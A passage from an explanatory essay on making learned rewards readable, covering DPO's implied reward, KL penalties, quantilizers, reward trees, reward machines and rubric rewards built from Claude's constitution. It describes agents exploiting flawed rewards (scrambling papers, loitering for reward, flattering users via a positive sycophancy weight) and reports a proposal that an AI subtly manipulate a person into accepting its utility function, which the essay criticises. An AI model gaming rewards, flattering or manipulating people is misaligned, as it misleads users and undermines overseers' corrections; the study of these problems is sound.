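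Developers can then fit the policy directly to people's comparisons. This loses no generality, because under mild assumptions every set of rewards that the Bradley–Terry model can tell apart corresponds to some policy. But it leaves no separate reward model to inspect. To find the reward for an answer, a reviewer has to run two language models and compare the probabilities they assign to it, which gives a single number with no explanation.

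When she doesn't have the reference model, she can use a common shortcut described in *Reward Auditor* (2025), treating the reference probability as 1 for every answer and using only the policy's own probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, this gives a gap of 2.20 in our example whatever the reference policy was. If the reference policy was 80/20, that gap is almost three times too large, and if it was 95/5, the shortcut ranks the wrong answer first.

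*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the reference policy strongly favours the answer people like less. Suppose it gives the better answer a probability of 5%, and 73% of people prefer that answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy still gives the better answer only about 13% of the time. Yang and colleagues show that DPO's training loss can fall while the policy continues to favour the worse answer, and they conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases. That conclusion seems too strong, because both methods would arrive at the same 13% with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough network. The problem therefore starts with the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that makes the policy favour the answer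 people prefer.

Unlike a quantilizer, this penalty does not limit how much more likely an action can become. Suppose the reference policy shreds papers once in 1,000 times, and a mistake in the reward function gives shredding a reward of 20 and everything else 0. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of shredding become about 485,000 to 1. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would shred the papers at most 1% of the time.

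The reference policy may be only a guess about how a trusted person behaves. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the reference policy is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy, the penalty is no longer a reliable way to control an advanced agent. For instance, a cleaner might never shred anything, while a model that predicts the cleaner is unsure and gives shredding a probability of one in 1,000. A robot that always shredded would receive an infinite penalty if it were compared with the actual cleaner, but a penalty of only $\beta \log 1000$, or 6.9 when $\beta = 1$, if it were compared with the prediction. To predict the robot, the owner therefore has to know both the person whom the reference policy imitates and how the model predicts behavior it has not seen.

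### The penalty as an adversary

The penalty has something in common with Murphy, the imagined opponent of infra-Bayesianism. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, proved that an agent with a penalty of this kind acts as if an adversary could change its rewards within certain limits. The adversary subtracts an amount $\Delta(y)$ from the reward for each option, and in a single decision the two descriptions agree exactly:

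$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \min_{\Delta} E_\pi[r - \Delta] \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1$$

The constraint means that the adversary can't lower every reward. If it takes something from one option, it usually has to add something to another. Its most damaging choice is $\Delta(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. With an even reference policy, $\beta = 1$ and rewards of 2.20 and 0, the agent picks A 90% of the time, and the adversary changes the rewards as follows:

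| Option | Original reward | Amount subtracted | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 0.59 | 1.61 |
| B | 0 | −1.61 | 1.61 |

The two options are now worth the same, so the agent has no reason to change how often it picks each one. The amount subtracted is DPO's implied reward, apart from the constant. The same expression therefore measures both how strongly the policy favors an option and how large a fall in that option's reward the policy guards against.

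The protection is limited because the adversary can subtract at most $\beta \log(1/p)$ from an option that the reference policy picks with probability $p$. For the robot that might shred papers, that maximum is 6.9, far less than the mistake of 20. A higher $\beta$ gives more protection but makes the robot less useful. Brekelmans and colleagues saw this trade-off in a grid game where the agent earned 5 for collecting a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. Agents with a stronger penalty could withstand larger changes in these rewards, but their guaranteed value was lower.

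### Targets, several objectives and contests

An aspiration-based agent has a target to hit and no utility function to maximise. For example, it may have to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a number $t$, or keep it within a range. The agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals that any plan could achieve, and it can hit every target between them if its model of the world is correct. At each step it can choose one action that would leave it at or below the target, with expected total $l$, and one that would leave it at or above, with expected total $h$. It then picks the second with the probability $p$ that satisfies

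$$p\,h + (1-p)\,l = t$$

A target such as "an average of 20 degrees in the study" is easy to read, but a robot could meet it by keeping the room at 18 degrees half the time and 22 the other half, or by alternating between 0 and 40. Designers can use this freedom to favour plans that change little or have predictable results. The owner therefore has to read the designers' criteria for choosing between plans as well as the target.

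Soft maximin is for agents with several objectives, such as tidiness and the safety of papers. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, put each objective's score $x_i$ through a curve that makes losses count for more than gains, then add up the results:

$$U = \sum_i f(c_i x_i), \qquad f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

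With both scale factors $c_i$ at 1, an action that scores 3 on tidiness and −2 on safety is worth 1.4 − 6.4 = −5, so the robot does nothing, which is worth 0. Under a simple sum, the action would be worth 1 and the robot would take it. An action that scores 20 and −0.1 is worth about 2.9, so the robot takes it, although strict maximin would rule it out because one score is negative. Smith and colleagues wanted to avoid such refusals because, with dozens of objectives, nearly every action makes at least one slightly worse. In a set of small grid games, agents using the curve above learned faster than agents using an earlier method based on thresholds. The scale factors need as much attention as the scores. If both are 0.1, the action that scored 3 and −2 is worth slightly more than 0, and the robot takes it.

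Maximal lotteries rank policies by their chance of winning a contest, not by the size of their utility. In *Maximal lotteries for value learning*, a robot called Bob buys fruit for Ann, who likes only apples, only bananas or only oranges, each with probability 1/3. He can buy ten of one fruit or a basket with one of each. Bob imagines another robot, Carl, facing the same choice, and whoever produces the better outcome for Ann wins. Bob picks a policy, or a random mixture of policies, that no rival can beat more than half the time. If Ann values each piece of the right fruit at 1, ten apples have an expected utility of 3.3 and the basket has 1, but the basket wins two contests out of three. For the same reason, Bob would choose a certain $10 for her over a 10% chance of $1,000, but a 60% chance of $101 over a certain $100. In general, a chance $x$ of the larger sum beats an independent chance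 $y$ of the smaller one if $x > y/(1+y)$. Ann can check Bob's table from the order of the outcomes alone, but to predict his choice she also has to know all the alternatives and the probability he assigns to each of her possible tastes. Unlike the maximin learner choosing between plans A and B, Bob always has a reason to find out what she likes if asking is free.

Soft optimisation is a general name for rules that pursue a high score without going all the way. One version works like a quantilizer but derives the fraction $q$ from an assumption about how wrong the utility function is. If the function overestimates the cleaners' actions by at most $k$ on average and never underestimates, the quantilizer's true expected utility is at least

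$$E_{Q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

The agent chooses the $q$ that maximizes this guarantee. In the desk example, an average overestimate of 1 leads to $q = 0.4$ and a guarantee of 4.65, while an average overestimate of 0.1 leads to $q = 0.15$ and a guarantee of 8.4. Under other assumptions about the errors, the best rule may also leave out the actions with the highest scores, because those are the most likely to be mistakes. The owner then has to judge a claim about the errors in a utility function. This is harder than judging the function itself, but the owner can at least see from the claim why the robot is as cautious as it is.

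### The lowest of several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores for each answer. An answer then gets a high reward only if every model gives it one. Suppose three models score two answers to the same prompt:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Model 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 6.3 | 5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 |

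The average favours A and the minimum favours B. Taking the minimum protects against errors that only some of the models make. In the example of the optimiser's curse, the highest of a hundred estimates averaged about 2.5, although every option was worth zero. If five models with independent errors score each option and we take the minimum, the highest result is typically about 0.3. But if all five models make the same errors, it is still 2.5. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can easily share errors, such as overrating padding, because the comparisons reflect the habits of the people who made them.

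A display could show the reviewer which model gave each minimum score. In the example, she would see "Answer A: 1, from model 3". She could then check A for a fault that the other models' scores didn't reflect and, if she found none, collect more comparisons to correct model 3. Without the label, she might try to correct model 1, but lowering its score from 9 to 5 would leave the minimum at 1.

The label explains the robot's choice between these two answers but is less useful for predicting its next choice. Each minimum may come from a different model, so no single model's scores describe the system's objective. The reviewer also needs to see the scores that did not set the minimum, because removing model 3 would raise A's value to 9 and leave B's at 4, a much larger change than the original gap between them suggests. The label "model 3" only identifies a neural network, so she still has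 to guess why that network gave A a low score.

Another problem is that the minimum depends on where each model puts its zero, which comparisons leave undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier researchers shifted rewards so that they averaged zero. If we do this for each model in the table, model 1's scores become 1.5 and −1.5, model 2's become 2.5 and −2.5, and model 3's become −2 and 2. The minimum is now −2 for A and −2.5 for B, so the system picks A. Every model still makes the same predictions about people's preferences, and the same models still set the two minimums. The reviewer therefore could not tell from the labels that the choice depends on the zero points.

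### What an equivalent utility function leaves out

The respondent in the exchange with Dearnaley wanted AI systems whose actual reasoning is non-extremising, even if the result is equivalent to maximising some function. A critic might reply that this makes no difference, since an equivalent maximiser behaves the same way.

Whether a system quantilizes or maximises matters to someone trying to read its values. The quantilizer shreds the papers 5% of the time, stacks them 70% of the time and straightens them 25% of the time. An expected-utility maximiser picks at random only between options that it values equally. A utility function that explains the robot's behaviour as maximising would therefore have to give all three actions the same value, for example 1 each, with 0 for leaving the desk alone. The owner would conclude that the robot values stacking her papers and destroying them equally.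 A maximiser with this function could also shred the papers every time, because the function doesn't favour a 5% rate over any other.

The equivalent function also doesn't show what would happen if the setup changed. The robot shreds the papers 5% of the time because cleaners do so 1% of the time and the quantilizer multiplies this by five. Lowering $q$ from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the figure to 10%, but a column of ones doesn't show this. The implied reward of a language model has a similar limitation while training continues. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* points out that this reward changes whenever the policy does, so the formula does not show that training is maximising any fixed reward.

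If the owner can see the utilities, the base distribution and the fraction separately, she can save her papers either by correcting the 10 for shredding or by removing shredding from the base distribution. If she removes shredding, the robot will never do it, even if nobody notices that the 10 is wrong.

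## Utility functions built from small readable parts

Designers can also build the utility function itself from pieces small enough for a person to judge one at a time. The respondent in the exchange with Dearnaley similarly wanted hypotheses that can be combined. A robot might have one hypothesis about its owner's papers and another about her plants, and use both when it has to water a plant that stands on a stack of letters. Each hypothesis is easy to read alone, but neither gives the value of a healthy plant compared with dry letters, so someone has to supply a rule for combining them.

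### Partial preferences

Armstrong proposed such a rule in a 2019 research agenda, which he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). His basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison a person makes within her own small mental model of a situation. Someone going to the cinema might picture the film, herself, and a friend, and prefer that the friend come rather than stay at home. Her model leaves out nearly everything else in the universe, so one cannot derive a general rule from it.

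Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because he and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they choose. Locating them there is itself a normative assumption, which the designers have to supply. The procedure then works roughly as follows:

1. Ask the person short hypothetical questions, each of which calls up a single comparison. Long descriptions might create preferences that she did not have before.
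2. Give each comparison a weight for its strength, and reduce the weight if the situation is far from ordinary life.
3. Group similar comparisons and extend them to all situations. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere.
4. Combine the results into one utility function.

Meta-preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, can change the weights. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the procedure therefore starts with the highest level of preferences and updates itself before moving to the next level down.

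Armstrong first planned to add up the weighted preferences, but found that this fails, as he explains in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, B to D and B to E, all equally strongly. If each comparison adds half a point to the preferred option and takes half a point from the other, A and B both end up with 1 because B wins more comparisons, even though she prefers A to B. One more win would put B ahead of A.

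He therefore chooses utilities that make each gap as close as possible to the strength $w_i$ of the comparison:

$$\min_U \sum_i w_i \Big( w_i - \big[U(\text{better}_i) - U(\text{worse}_i)\big] \Big)^2$$

With every strength at 1 and B at 0, A gets 0.67, C gets −0.67, and D and E get −1. A is now above B, but a reader could still misunderstand the numbers, since C is above D although the person never compared them. If her comparisons fall into unconnected groups, such as one about papers and one about plants, they don't determine how far apart the groups' utilities are, and Armstrong's rule gives both groups the same average. Scrambled papers and a dead plant could then have equal utilities only because of this rule.

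Some partial preferences disappear from the result. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* gives the example of someone who thinks Australian cities get nicer as one goes clockwise along the coast, a circular preference. With three cities and equal strengths, the formula above gives all three the same utility, so a reader would think the person had no opinion about them.

Armstrong accepts that human preferences are far from being a utility function, but he wants to end with one because he thinks it would be stable. In the interview, he argues that agents with other kinds of preferences lose value pointlessly, and that this would push their preferences towards a utility function anyway, possibly in a direction nobody controls. His argument supports consistency, but a consistent function can still be unreadable. He says the ideal version would draw on millions of comparisons that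 the person never made.

He also expects people to reject a machine's account of what they really want, just because a machine imposed it. As remedies, he considers involving the person in building the function, or having the AI subtly manipulate her into accepting it if the designers are confident that it is safe. Manipulation would defeat the purpose of letting her read the function, since the designers need her objections to find out that it is wrong.

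Nobody has built the full system, and step 3 is a major obstacle. One reader of the agenda valued positive conscious experiences but did not know how to extend this preference to every possible physical system, because he could not tell which systems have minds. Armstrong replied that this was a problem of connecting concepts to the world, and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it. The procedure cannot combine anything until it has those concepts.

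### Models with a stated range of validity

In Dearnaley's proposal, one component of the AI plans actions, and another, the evaluator, estimates how much people would like the results. The evaluator is a collection of equations, checklists, written descriptions, software and statistical models, possibly including some neural networks. Each part comes with an estimate of where it stops being valid. He expects this mix because science also uses different models for different subjects. Economists, for example, don't calculate prices from the laws of physics.

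The household robot might use a survey-based formula to predict how comfortable people are at temperatures between 15 and 28 degrees, and a checklist for desks used for office work. If the room reaches 35 degrees, or the desk holds a half-finished jigsaw, the robot has no valid model for that situation and should be cautious or ask. The owner can correct where each model applies as well as what it contains. For example, she might agree with every item on the checklist but object to the robot using it on jigsaws.

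However, the stated range is itself an estimate. If nobody has thought of jigsaws, "valid for desks" will look correct, and the robot will apply the checklist with confidence. Dearnaley says he knows of no way to build all this from a neural network alone. He also thinks AI systems would probably develop most of the parts, so people would have to check models that no person had written.

### Inferring values from other values

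People can predict wishes that they have never seen anyone express. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of a complete stranger who surely does not want a scorpion in his bedroom. We know this because a scorpion would threaten things that he almost certainly values, such as his health. De Font-Reaulx argues that a value learner could make the same kind of inference if it represented *why* people value things. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome $o$ as

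$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \Big( E[V(x_i) \mid o] - E[V(x_i) \mid \text{not } o] \Big)$$

where $r(o)$ is the value that the person places on $o$ for its own sake, and each $x_i$ is something that she believes $o$ affects.

In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she does not want the flu. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccination has no value in itself, so its total value is −5 − (−20) = 15. A plain utility table would list only "vaccinated: 15", and a learner might conclude that Miriam values injections for their own sake. If the table also gives the reason, a reader can correct the −100 or either of the two risks. The learner can also work out that the vaccination would be worth nothing to someone already immune.

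Reasons would help the household robot too. Its owner's choice between two pictures of her study did not show what it should do with the recipes on the kitchen table. If the robot knows that she wants the papers in her study in order because she is using them to write a book, it can infer that the order of the recipes matters less.

De Font-Reaulx reports no experiments, and the method requires the learner to know in advance what the person values for its own sake, what she believes, and which outcomes are relevant. If the model leaves out the vaccine's side effects, for instance, the calculated value will be too high, even if every number in the model is right. He also leaves open what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because she wrongly thinks it's harmless, though a readable model would at least show that the value depends on a false belief.

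### Linear rewards over named features

Researchers have built simpler systems that learn from comparisons. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features that somebody chose and named beforehand:

$$R(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) note that early work often used linear rewards, which are easy to interpret but too limited for complex tasks. In a linear reward, a weight of −40 on "papers out of order" means that each unit of disorder lowers the reward by 40.

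A linear reward assumes that a feature is worth the same whatever the other features are. Suppose the robot's owner gives 5 to an open window on a hot day, 5 to a closed window on a cold day, and 0 to the other two combinations. A linear reward has to give an open window the same bonus in all weather, so the best fit scores all four combinations at 2.5. Anyone reading its weights would conclude that she doesn't care about the window. The designers could add a feature for "open and hot", but only if they already suspected that the window's value to her depended on the weather.

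Targets cause a similar problem. In one of Bewley and colleagues' flying tasks, a pilot should stay at a distance of 20 from another aircraft. A weight on distance can only favour being closer or farther away. To express the target, the designers need a feature for how far the distance is from 20, so they must know the right distance before learning starts.

If a feature is missing, the learner assigns its value to features that tend to occur with it. A reward with no feature for the order of papers might put a large weight on "robot stays out of the study". The robot then behaves well until the papers are in another room. A linear reward also needs an exchange rate between every pair of features, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that some values are incommensurable, so some pairs may have no such rate.

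### Reward trees

A reward tree replaces the sum with a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, and each path through the tests ends at a leaf with a fixed reward. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn such a tree in five steps:

1. People compare recordings of behaviour, and the learner gives each recording a total score that fits their answers.
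2. The learner divides each score equally among the recording's time steps, since it cannot know which of them earned the score.
3. Each leaf's reward is the average share of the time steps that fall into it.
4. The learner tries every available feature and threshold for a new split, keeps the one that most improves the fit, and repeats this up to a size limit.
5. It then prunes the tree by removing splits one at a time, and keeps the version that best combines accurate predictions with a small number of leaves.

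If recording $i$ has a score of $g_i$, lasts $T_i$ steps and spends $n_{i\ell}$ of them in leaf $\ell$, the leaf's reward is

$$r_\ell = \frac{\sum_i n_{i\ell}\, g_i / T_i}{\sum_i n_{i\ell}}$$

Bewley and Lecue tried this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, driving a car to a goal, and crossing a maze with lava to reach food. They used 600 to 620 comparisons, about an hour of a person's time. When a program made the comparisons using the true reward, agents trained on the trees performed as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on that reward. When 62 people made the comparisons in a survey, the pendulum and spacecraft agents still did well, but the car and maze agents failed.

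The car's tree shows what went wrong. It correctly gave the highest reward for being close to the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point, and in some places it rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started out facing right, and in most of the successful recordings the goal was also to the right, so the car had driven forward. The learner credited every time step in a successful recording, so it rewarded staying in the corridor for its own sake. The maze agent failed for a similar reason. Most recordings that reached the top third of the maze went on to the food, so the tree rewarded the whole area, and the agent could collect reward there without continuing to the food.

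In another experiment, one person gave feedback while the spacecraft was learning. The tree stopped changing after 100 attempts. At that point it rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the spacecraft crashed. Bewley and Lecue then spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the landings became softer. They found these faults by reading the trees, but fixed this one by changing when they collected feedback rather than by editing the leaves.

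### Reward trees for aircraft handling

Bewley and colleagues later applied reward trees to simulated fast jets. With engineers, they chose 30 features, including distance to another aircraft, altitude and roll. The tasks were to turn and fly in formation, to chase an aircraft that moved erratically, and to approach a runway. Formulas supplied the 1,000 comparisons for each run because real pilots would have been expensive. The table gives the median result of ten runs. A score of 0 is as good as training on the formula itself, and 1 is as bad as flying at random.

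| Task | Neural network reward | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The trees had about 20 leaves and did slightly worse than the neural networks on every task. The gap was largest for Follow, which had the simplest formula, a weighted sum of three features. A linear reward could represent that formula exactly, while a tree has to approximate each slope with steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees may compare better when the true reward is more complicated, but say this needs more testing. Both the trees and the neural networks held up until about 20% of the comparisons were wrong.

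These results are encouraging for trees with the right features. Every formula used only features from the list of 30, so the study could not test what happens when a pilot cares about something the engineers left out.

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, examined a 17-leaf tree for the chase task. Like the formula, it gave a low reward below an altitude of 50. They could trace this leaf to 30 time steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons between a flight that dropped into this leaf and one that stayed in the neighbouring leaf above it, the formula always ranked the higher flight first. But the tree did not learn the ideal distance of 20; its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. It also used features that the formula did not. One leaf gave a high reward for being far from the other aircraft, based on a single time step in an otherwise excellent flight.

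### Repairing a four-leaf tree

The robot's owner might find the same kind of mistake in a small tree. This one gives a reward for each minute and lists the evidence behind it:

- The papers are out of order.
  - At least 80% of the desk is clear: **0.9** (1 minute from 1 recording)
  - Less than 80% is clear: **−0.8** (140 minutes from 22 recordings)
- The papers are in order.
  - At least 50% of the desk is clear: **0.6** (210 minutes from 30 recordings)
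  - Less than 50% is clear: **0.1** (160 minutes from 25 recordings)

The top leaf is clearly wrong. A robot that maximised this reward would scramble the papers and keep the desk clear, because that earns 0.9 a minute instead of 0.6. The owner opens the recording behind the leaf and sees a 20-minute evening with a score of 18. For one minute, the robot lifted her papers to wipe the desk, then put them back in order. She liked the evening as a whole, and that minute received an equal share of the score, 18/20 = 0.9.

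She can remove the split on how clear the desk is from the branch where the papers are out of order. The merged leaf then has a reward of (1 × 0.9 + 140 × (−0.8))/141 = −0.79, so scrambling the papers is penalized again. She could also change the 0.9 by hand, but the aircraft version of the method grows a new tree from scratch after each recording, which would erase her edit. Comparing recordings in which the robot leaves a clear desk and scrambled papers would be a more durable repair, because the next tree would have better evidence.

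An odd leaf isn't always a mistake, because a reward can look wrong and still produce good behaviour, as with potential shaping. The chase tree penalised moving away from the other aircraft, although the chase formula had no such penalty. Bewley and colleagues think this may have helped the agent learn.

If the robot has no feature for the order of papers, the owner cannot repair the tree, because ordered and scrambled papers end up in the same leaves and get the same reward whatever values the owner chooses. The learner may also split on something that happened to be present with the scrambled papers, such as a lamp being on. Bewley and Lecue record how much the scores vary within each leaf. A large spread might suggest that something is missing, but it would not show what.

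### Reward machines and program code

A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives rewards that depend on what has already happened. It consists of a few numbered states and rules for moving between them. For example, an owner might want a robot to water the plants before it tidies the desk, since it might spill water on the papers. The machine starts in state 0 and moves to state 1 once the plants are watered. Tidying the desk gives a reward of 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. An owner who wants the opposite order can see which rule to change. The designers have to choose the events in advance, here "plants watered" and "desk tidied", and provide a detector for each. If there is no event for a spill, the machine stays in state 1 and still gives 10 for tidying a wet desk.

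A reward can also be an ordinary computer program, which can include sums, tests, targets and memory of earlier events:

```
def reward(room):
    r = 10 * room.share_of_desk_clear
    if room.papers_out_of_order:
        r = r - 40
    return r
```

Someone who knows a little programming can find the 40 and change it. Language models can now write such programs. In 2023, researchers at Nvidia and several universities presented Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 writes reward code for simulated robots, receives data on how each part of the reward changed during training, and revises the code. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. This is evidence that code can make a good reward, but it does not show that people can find mistakes in it.

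The program above depends on a component that computes `papers_out_of_order`. Designers could use a neural network that takes a photograph as input, or prompt a language model for an assessment. If the component only checks whether the sheets form a neat pile, the robot can shuffle every page and straighten the edges without penalty. The owner would find no mistake in the program itself, because the name describes what she wants and the mistake is in the detector.

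## Rewards written as weighted criteria in plain language

A language model can take the place of the detector that checks whether the owner's papers are out of order. Designers give it a sentence, such as "the papers are in the order in which the owner left them", and ask for a score. They can write similar sentences about things that no sensor measures, such as tact or honesty. A reward of this kind takes four steps to build:

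1. Developers split a written statement of values into separate criteria.
2. A language model, the scorer, rates each response on each criterion.
3. A statistical procedure finds a weight for each criterion, so that the weighted sum predicts which responses people (or an AI system standing in for them) prefer.
4. People read the weights, change the ones they disagree with, and train a system on the result.

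The list of criteria is called a rubric. Suppose a user shows an assistant her poem and says she loves it. The rubric's criteria are helpfulness, accuracy and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The fitted weights are 1 for helpfulness, 1 for accuracy and +0.5 for sycophancy.

| Response | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Sycophancy | Reward with +0.5 | Reward with −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
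| Praises the whole poem | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Points out two weak lines | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With the fitted weights, the flattering response beats the honest one 9 to 8. A developer who reads the list can see that sycophancy has a positive weight. If she changes it to −0.5, the honest response wins 8 to 5. Lowering it to +0.3 would not be enough, because the flattering response would still score 8.2. The honest response wins only when the weight is below 0.25.

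### Fixed features and separate rubrics

Early versions of these rewards used a short list of features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a compositional preference model by Go and colleagues that scores text on 13 fixed features and weights them by regression. Anyone can read the 13 weights, but such a short list may easily leave something out.

Gunjal and colleagues (2025) used rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning. Each prompt has its own criteria, so a question about chest pain and a question about chemistry get different lists, and the developers choose the weights by hand. Separate criteria for each prompt cover far more situations, but they also leave far more to read. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, counted 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, or about 26 each. At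 that rate, the 12,519 medical prompts in their training set would come with more than 300,000 criteria, each of which a person could understand, though nobody is going to read them all.

### Claude's constitution as 329 criteria

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, wrote a single rubric for all prompts. They started from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude, a long document about how Claude should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the document into sections and drafted the criteria. Each criterion has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale with a description of every level, and notes for the scorer. The researchers wanted the criteria to meet four requirements:

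- Coverage: the rubric should include a broad range of behaviours, because changing the weight on one behaviour may shift others that the rubric leaves out.
- Coherence: each criterion should capture one behaviour. An early criterion for political balance became two, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. This distinguishes a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither.
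- Monotonicity: a higher score should always mean more of the behaviour. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so these are separate criteria and not the two ends of one scale.
- Judgeability: the scorer should be able to apply the criterion with the information it has. The researchers left out deliberate underperformance, because one response doesn't reveal what the model could have done.

A language model repeatedly scored the same responses against the draft criteria, and AI editors reworded criteria that produced inconsistent scores or missed the intended behaviour. The final rubric has 329 criteria, and about 60% concern avoiding harm and being helpful. Many describe situations that hardly ever arose in the experiments, so Gaebler and colleagues used only 89. They kept criteria whose scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no criterion that applies 10% of the time, and added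 any others they planned to adjust.

They ran the experiments on three open models: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each model first scored a set of candidate responses on the 89 criteria. It then read the full constitution and ranked the same candidates by repeatedly picking the best one left. The reward for a response $y$ is the weighted sum of its scores $\phi_k(y)$, and the fitting procedure looks for the weights $\beta_k$ that make the observed rankings most likely:

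$$r(y) = \sum_k \beta_k\,\phi_k(y), \qquad P(y \text{ picked from } C) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in C} e^{r(y')}}$$

where $C$ is the set of candidates still left. With two candidates this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

No people took part in the ranking, so the weights describe how each model applied the constitution, which may differ from how people would apply it. To check their rewards, Gaebler and colleagues compared them with those of established neural reward models on requests where helpfulness and safety conflict. For Gemma and Qwen, the rubric agreed with the neural models about as well as the neural models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS, and for all three models on other kinds of request.

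### Reading a fitted weight

A weight is easy to read, but readers can easily misjudge its importance because that also depends on the criterion's scale. A weight of 0.5 can change the reward by up to 2 points if scores run from 0 to 4, but by only 1 point if they run from 0 to 2.

Overlapping criteria are harder to deal with. Suppose every response used to fit the weights scored the same on "gives specific advice" as on "gives advice the user can act on". Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 3 and −1 would then fit the rankings equally well, but someone who saw the −1 would conclude that the reward penalised practical advice. Gaebler and colleagues fitted 89 weights to about 800 rankings for each model, so some of their weights may be unreliable in this way even if the total predicts the rankings well. Their coherence requirement reduces the problem, but distinct behaviours can still occur together.

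The names of criteria can also mislead. The criterion "Firm under seemingly compelling arguments" covers users who try to argue the model into breaking an absolute rule. A response scores 0 if the model stands firm and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive, so a high score means the model was *not* firm. A reader who saw a negative weight beside this name might think the reward discouraged firmness and mistakenly reverse the sign.

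### Political lean, helpfulness and harm

To test whether changing a weight has the effect a reader would expect, Gaebler and colleagues trained models on modified rewards. For each prompt, they picked the response with the highest reward from a small, ready-made pool and trained the model to imitate it. The prompts and pools were the same for every model, so only the weights could explain a difference between the trained models.

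The first test used 2,000 questions on 25 political topics in the United States. The researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, or the reverse. Another language model judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer better. All three models moved in the intended direction, including on seven topics left out of training, such as abortion and gun control. The trained models covered about as wide a political range as the existing models in the comparison.

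In the second test, the researchers raised the weights on four helpfulness criteria and left the harm criteria unchanged. The trained models became more helpful but also more harmful. Some trade-off was inevitable because the researchers had chosen requests for which the more helpful of two responses was also less safe. A developer can use the weights to choose a point along this trade-off, but the method doesn't determine which point is right.

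The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weights made some of the most conservative models more liberal, especially versions of Gemma. Scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following changed little between settings, although some trained models did worse than the originals.

These results support the premise that a correction changes behaviour as the person making it expects, at least for a few of the 89 criteria. They are stronger evidence than a change in the reward's rankings would have been, because the researchers measured new responses that the trained models wrote.

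### A positive weight on sycophancy

Claude's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. Gemma was given the constitution when it ranked the responses, but the sycophancy weight fitted to its rankings was positive, so the reward increased with flattery. Qwen's weight was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative.

This doesn't prove that Gemma picked responses *because* they were sycophantic, since they may have had some other quality that it ranked highly. But a system trained on the reward would gain from sycophancy either way, and the developers could see the problem from the positive sign before any training. A neural reward model with the same fault would have had no such number to inspect.

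The criterion had to be fixed before its weight was meaningful. The first draft scored features such as praising language, although a good poem deserves praise. In the version Gaebler and colleagues replaced it with, the scorer removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response from the same model, and checks whether the model's judgement of the work has changed. If the model gives a poem 5 out of 5 when the user says they love it but 3 when the user gives no opinion, the first response is sycophantic, regardless of its tone.

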